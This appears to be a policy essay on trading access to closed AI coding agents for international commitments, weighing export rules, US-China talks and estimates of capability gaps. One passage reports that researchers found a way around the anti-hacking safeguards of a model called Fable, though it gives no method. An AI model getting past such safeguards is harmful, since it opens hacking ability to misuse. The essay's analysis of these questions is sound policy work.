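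Fedasiuk's critics also ask where K3's ability came from. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said that distillation could not explain K3's performance, although OpenAI has long blamed Chinese progress on copying. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an analyst named McGuire takes the copying claims more seriously and notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much K3 learned from that text, some of which could have come from the open web. If copying matters, r is larger than zero, but only by the amount an official offer would add to the copying that already happens through disguised accounts.

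CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro supports the opposite view, that the remaining gap at the top matters most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. Because the worry is that one side will reach a dangerous ability first, even a short lead could be valuable.

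But a lead in hacking differs from a lead in AI research, and a provider can sell one ability while holding back the other. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit its use for hacking. This separation is imperfect. The June order followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, although Anthropic called the problem narrow. A provider that sells research agents to a rival should assume that some hacking ability goes with them.

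In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that people who depend on coding agents will always pay more for the best one, and says he would pay $2,000 a month. That is $24,000 a year, or about 8% of the cost of a year's work at METR's rate of $150 an hour for 2,000 hours, so an agent that raised a researcher's output by 8% would justify the price. At a marginal uplift of 1.08, refusing access would set a rival back only about half a month a year (my calculation). Lambert's willingness to pay implies a minimum value for the best agents that is low enough to be compatible with both Fedasiuk's view and Amodei's.

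Lambert also thinks that many companies are pushing agents on staff who get little from them, so total spending overstates the benefit. He expects companies with closed models to release their best models to outside software later than in their own products, partly to prevent distillation. If they do, an agreement that promises access has to name the product, because "Claude" or "GPT" could mean a model well behind the one in the company's own products.

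### Proposals that trade access for commitments

Most proposals for AI treaties use access to attract countries that are far from the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several of them and suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade these countries to join, and that leading states might agree because sharing would win them customers. Under one of the proposals, certified states would also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

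*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led alliance that would jointly train a model and give users in member countries access to it. Members could reach the model through a central service, or the alliance could hand it to a licensed operator in each country. The paper also notes that many international agreements work as deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries share the benefits of genetic resources.

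These proposals all predate Kimi K3. A trade penalty is weaker if an uncertified country can download a model nearly as good as the closed ones, and a jointly trained model attracts members only while it is better than the free ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists restrictions on open source among the measures that countries could coordinate to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. If the makers of open models agreed to such limits, closed access would become a much stronger inducement. However, the strongest open models come from China, so the country that a provider most wants to persuade also has the most control over how good the alternative is.

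The United States once wrote a bargain like this into its export rules. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which tightened controls on chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Countries and companies that accepted security measures would get the best American models and the large groups of chips needed to train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the bargain was never tested.

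### What American law allows

On 19 November 2026, the same bureau replaced that framework with a rule about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a threshold amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's power, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly 15,800 points each. Data centres that already exceed the threshold for such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

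The new rule also removed the control on closed model weights (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). A company would therefore no longer need a licence under that control to place its model with an operator in a friendly country, though the operator might need one for the chips.

The lawyers' accounts do not suggest that the November rule requires a licence merely to let a foreign customer use a closed model, but the rule can affect that use indirectly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule's introduction counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company when someone else rents it to supply AI models to that company. If Anthropic served Claude to Alibaba from rented chips in Malaysia, the data centre could need a licence. Chips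 that stay in the United States seem to fall outside the rule, because it covers exports and transfers abroad, but nobody has tested this reading.

The June order to Anthropic did restrict the use of a closed model as a service, but its legal basis is doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. The cut-off did not last. Two weeks after issuing the order, the department exempted some trusted partners for Mythos 5, and by September Anthropic had a newer Fable model on general sale.

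Congress has considered a Remote Access Security Act that would let the bureau control cloud access to American technology, but the act has not become law (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 framework | Export of advanced chips and of some closed models' weights | Never fully enforced; rescinded on 19 November |
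| June letters to Anthropic | Foreign access to the Mythos and Fable models | Partly relaxed; under legal challenge |
| November rule | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies above a threshold | In force; open for comment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would cover remote access through the cloud | Not law |

Except for countries under general American sanctions, no standing rule in this list stops a company from selling access to a coding agent abroad. The closed companies' own policies exclude Chinese customers. An American negotiator therefore has only weak means of offering or withholding access as an inducement. The government can order a company to stop serving a country, though its authority to do so is contested, but it can't promise that Anthropic or OpenAI will serve one. To guarantee that, the companies would have to sign a supply contract alongside the agreement.

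The announced results of the US–China talks have not included access to models. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Before the November meeting, Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and afterwards he reported an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain on AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December.

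### A rival with its own laboratories

If China were denied access, its laboratories would fall back on K3.1 Pro or their own unreleased models, and some of their researchers would keep using closed agents anyway. If the fallback is three to six months behind and a quarter of the researchers evade the ban, a year of refusal would preserve about 0.8 to 2.4 months of the American lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* estimates that lead at seven months, so refusal would preserve between a tenth and a third of it.

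The value of those months depends on how they would be used. A company could test a new model for longer before releasing it, or a government could repair its infrastructure before hackers get better tools. If companies would just start the next training run sooner, the months do little for safety. They would still matter for commercial and military competition, but a provider that refuses access on safety grounds should be able to say what it would delay and for how long.

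An agreement might also cap the computing power that each side uses for training. Faster research would help the recipient get around the cap, because better algorithms need less computing power for the same result. If the return to research is about 1, a research speed-up of 1.09 to 1.38 would eventually reduce the computing power needed by 8% to 28% (calculated before accounting for leakage). In return for access, the provider could ask for a cap that is lower by the same percentage. This is one of the few cases in which a commitment directly offsets the downside of giving access.

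Other commitments must be worth the loss and quick to check. Tracking the location of AI chips is a good candidate because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues, it would make a secret data centre much less likely. If the provider reviews compliance every three months and the recipient cheats from the start, the recipient gains 0.2 to 0.6 months of research before it loses access. That risk is tolerable if the provider can detect the cheating within those three months.

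China probably wouldn't make a strong commitment in exchange for access alone. Letting foreigners track its chips would be a large concession, and at most 2.4 months a year is a small gain in return, particularly from a supplier that cut off every customer in June. China's few orders for the H200 also suggest that access alone wouldn't be enough. It could be one item in a larger package with chips or tariffs.

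For this recipient, the provider should keep refusing access by default. It should offer access to publicly sold products if it can get a verifiable commitment in return, but it should not make a larger concession to avoid offering that access. A provider that expects agents to soon do research unaided has reason to be stricter, because the estimate of 0.8 to 2.4 months would then be far too low.

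### A middle power without a frontier laboratory

For a country such as Singapore, the same steps give a different answer. If it accepts Chinese models, its fallback is K3.1 Pro, and being refused access would lose its AI researchers 1.0 to 1.8 months a year. If it avoids them, its fallback is the best American open-weight model, which was 177 days behind on 3 December, and the loss rises to 1.9 to 3.2 months (arithmetic). Some governments may feel pressure to avoid Chinese models. In October, the United States ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

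Almost none of this loss adds to the provider's lead, because the middle power isn't competing for the frontier. The risk is that closed agents reach China through it, for example through companies that resell accounts. If a tenth of China's researchers got closed agents this way, China would gain about 0.1 to 0.4 months a year (calculated from the leakage estimates above). Refusing the middle power would preserve at most that much of the provider's lead, which is too little to be useful.

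In return, the country can offer to check who uses its data centres and to enforce rules against chip smuggling. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that Singapore and eight other partners signed a declaration with the United States on 15 November that covers cooperation in enforcing such rules. So a provider should first find out whether its partner has already promised what it would be offering in exchange for access. The provider could ask for more specific steps, such as audits of data-centre customers or a ban on reselling accounts.

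On the day of the signing, the US government also released the November chip rule, which requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore. The United Arab Emirates, another signer, also faces a licence requirement. These requirements make it harder for both countries to run K3.1 Pro on their own hardware, so a closed service that runs on someone else's hardware becomes more valuable to them. The requirements may also make them wonder how dependable the provider is.

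China is making a competing offer. President Xi Jinping has promised to help developing countries build their AI abilities, and at a BRICS summit in New Delhi he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). If the platform came with enough chips, it would remove the main weakness of falling back on open-weight models. China's draft export controls could make new models harder to get, but they don't cover models already published.

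The provider should offer dependable access here. A promise of 90 days' notice before any cut-off, except for a breach, would address what happened in June.

### What should reopen the decision

Both answers depend on measurements that could be outdated within months. Four developments would change them enough to justify a new estimate before the next scheduled one.

| Development | Change in the estimate (arithmetic) | What to reconsider |
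|---|---|---|
| No strong open-weight release for another six months | K3.1 Pro's lag grows from 3 to 9 months, and refusal costs a middle power 2.8 to 4.6 months a year | Ask a middle power for a larger commitment |
| On unchanged private tests, the lag grows from 4 to 6 months | The value of access to a rival rises by 0.6 to 1.0 months a year | Cap the rival's use or supply older models |
| A closed agent completes research projects that open agents can't | The annual figures no longer apply | Hold that model back from a rival until someone has tested it |
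| Half of a rival's researchers evade the ban | Refusal preserves 0.5 to 1.5 months a year | Trade access for a commitment while it still has some value |

If open releases ended, it would mainly hurt middle powers, so a provider could ask more of them in return for access without changing its policy towards China.

Each round of private tests needs to use the same software and research tasks as the one before, because switching to harder tests can widen the measured gap overnight, as it did in the Artificial Analysis index in October.

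Checking the third condition requires running a test. Kirgis and colleagues' NeurIPS experiment would work if it also included open agents. If the human reviewers start accepting the closed agent's papers but keep rejecting the open agent's, the threshold has been reached.

### Writing the gap into an agreement

An agreement that offers access should state how large the gap is and when the parties will measure it again. Otherwise, either side can go on citing the figure that suits it long after it has stopped being true. The clause would name:

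- the closed agent and the open-weight fallback, with their versions and harnesses;
- the tests, and the body that runs them;
- the measured gap, with its range of uncertainty;
- the date of the next measurement, and the developments that bring it forward;
- what happens to access if the gap leaves an agreed range.

Most of this belongs in an annex that technical staff can update. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, mentions, it left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

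Both sides would have reasons to game the measurement. A provider that wants more in return for its agents could launch a new model just before the test to make the gap look larger. A recipient that wants to give less could make the gap look smaller by waiting until after the test to restrict its open models. Each side would have a reason to expose the other's tricks, but surprise test dates would help more. The parties should also agree on what happens if one of them blocks a measurement. Access could continue if the provider blocked it and lapse if the recipient did.

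Disputes over the tests are a more serious objection. The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that the lag depends on who picks the benchmarks, so if a treaty specified only a number of months, the parties could still disagree about how to measure it. Each side could contribute half of the private tasks, and both could agree on the scoring before seeing any results. But closed models run on their makers' computers, so a provider would see every task its agent attempted, including those the recipient contributed. The parties would have to write new tasks for every round, which costs money and makes the rounds harder to compare.

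Diplomacy may be too slow. The United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI incident channel, and in November observers were still asking whether the text would define an incident. A definition of the capability gap would be harder to agree on, and by the time the talks ended, newer agents could have replaced the ones it described.

The provider could avoid much of the measuring, and any negotiation over the gap, by promising the recipient each closed agent a set number of months after its public release. With a three-month delay, a recipient whose fallback is six months behind would gain 1.0 to 1.8 months of research a year, rather than 1.9 to 3.3 with no delay (arithmetic). However, if open models came to within three months of closed ones, the delayed agents would give the recipient no advantage, and it would lose its reason to comply.
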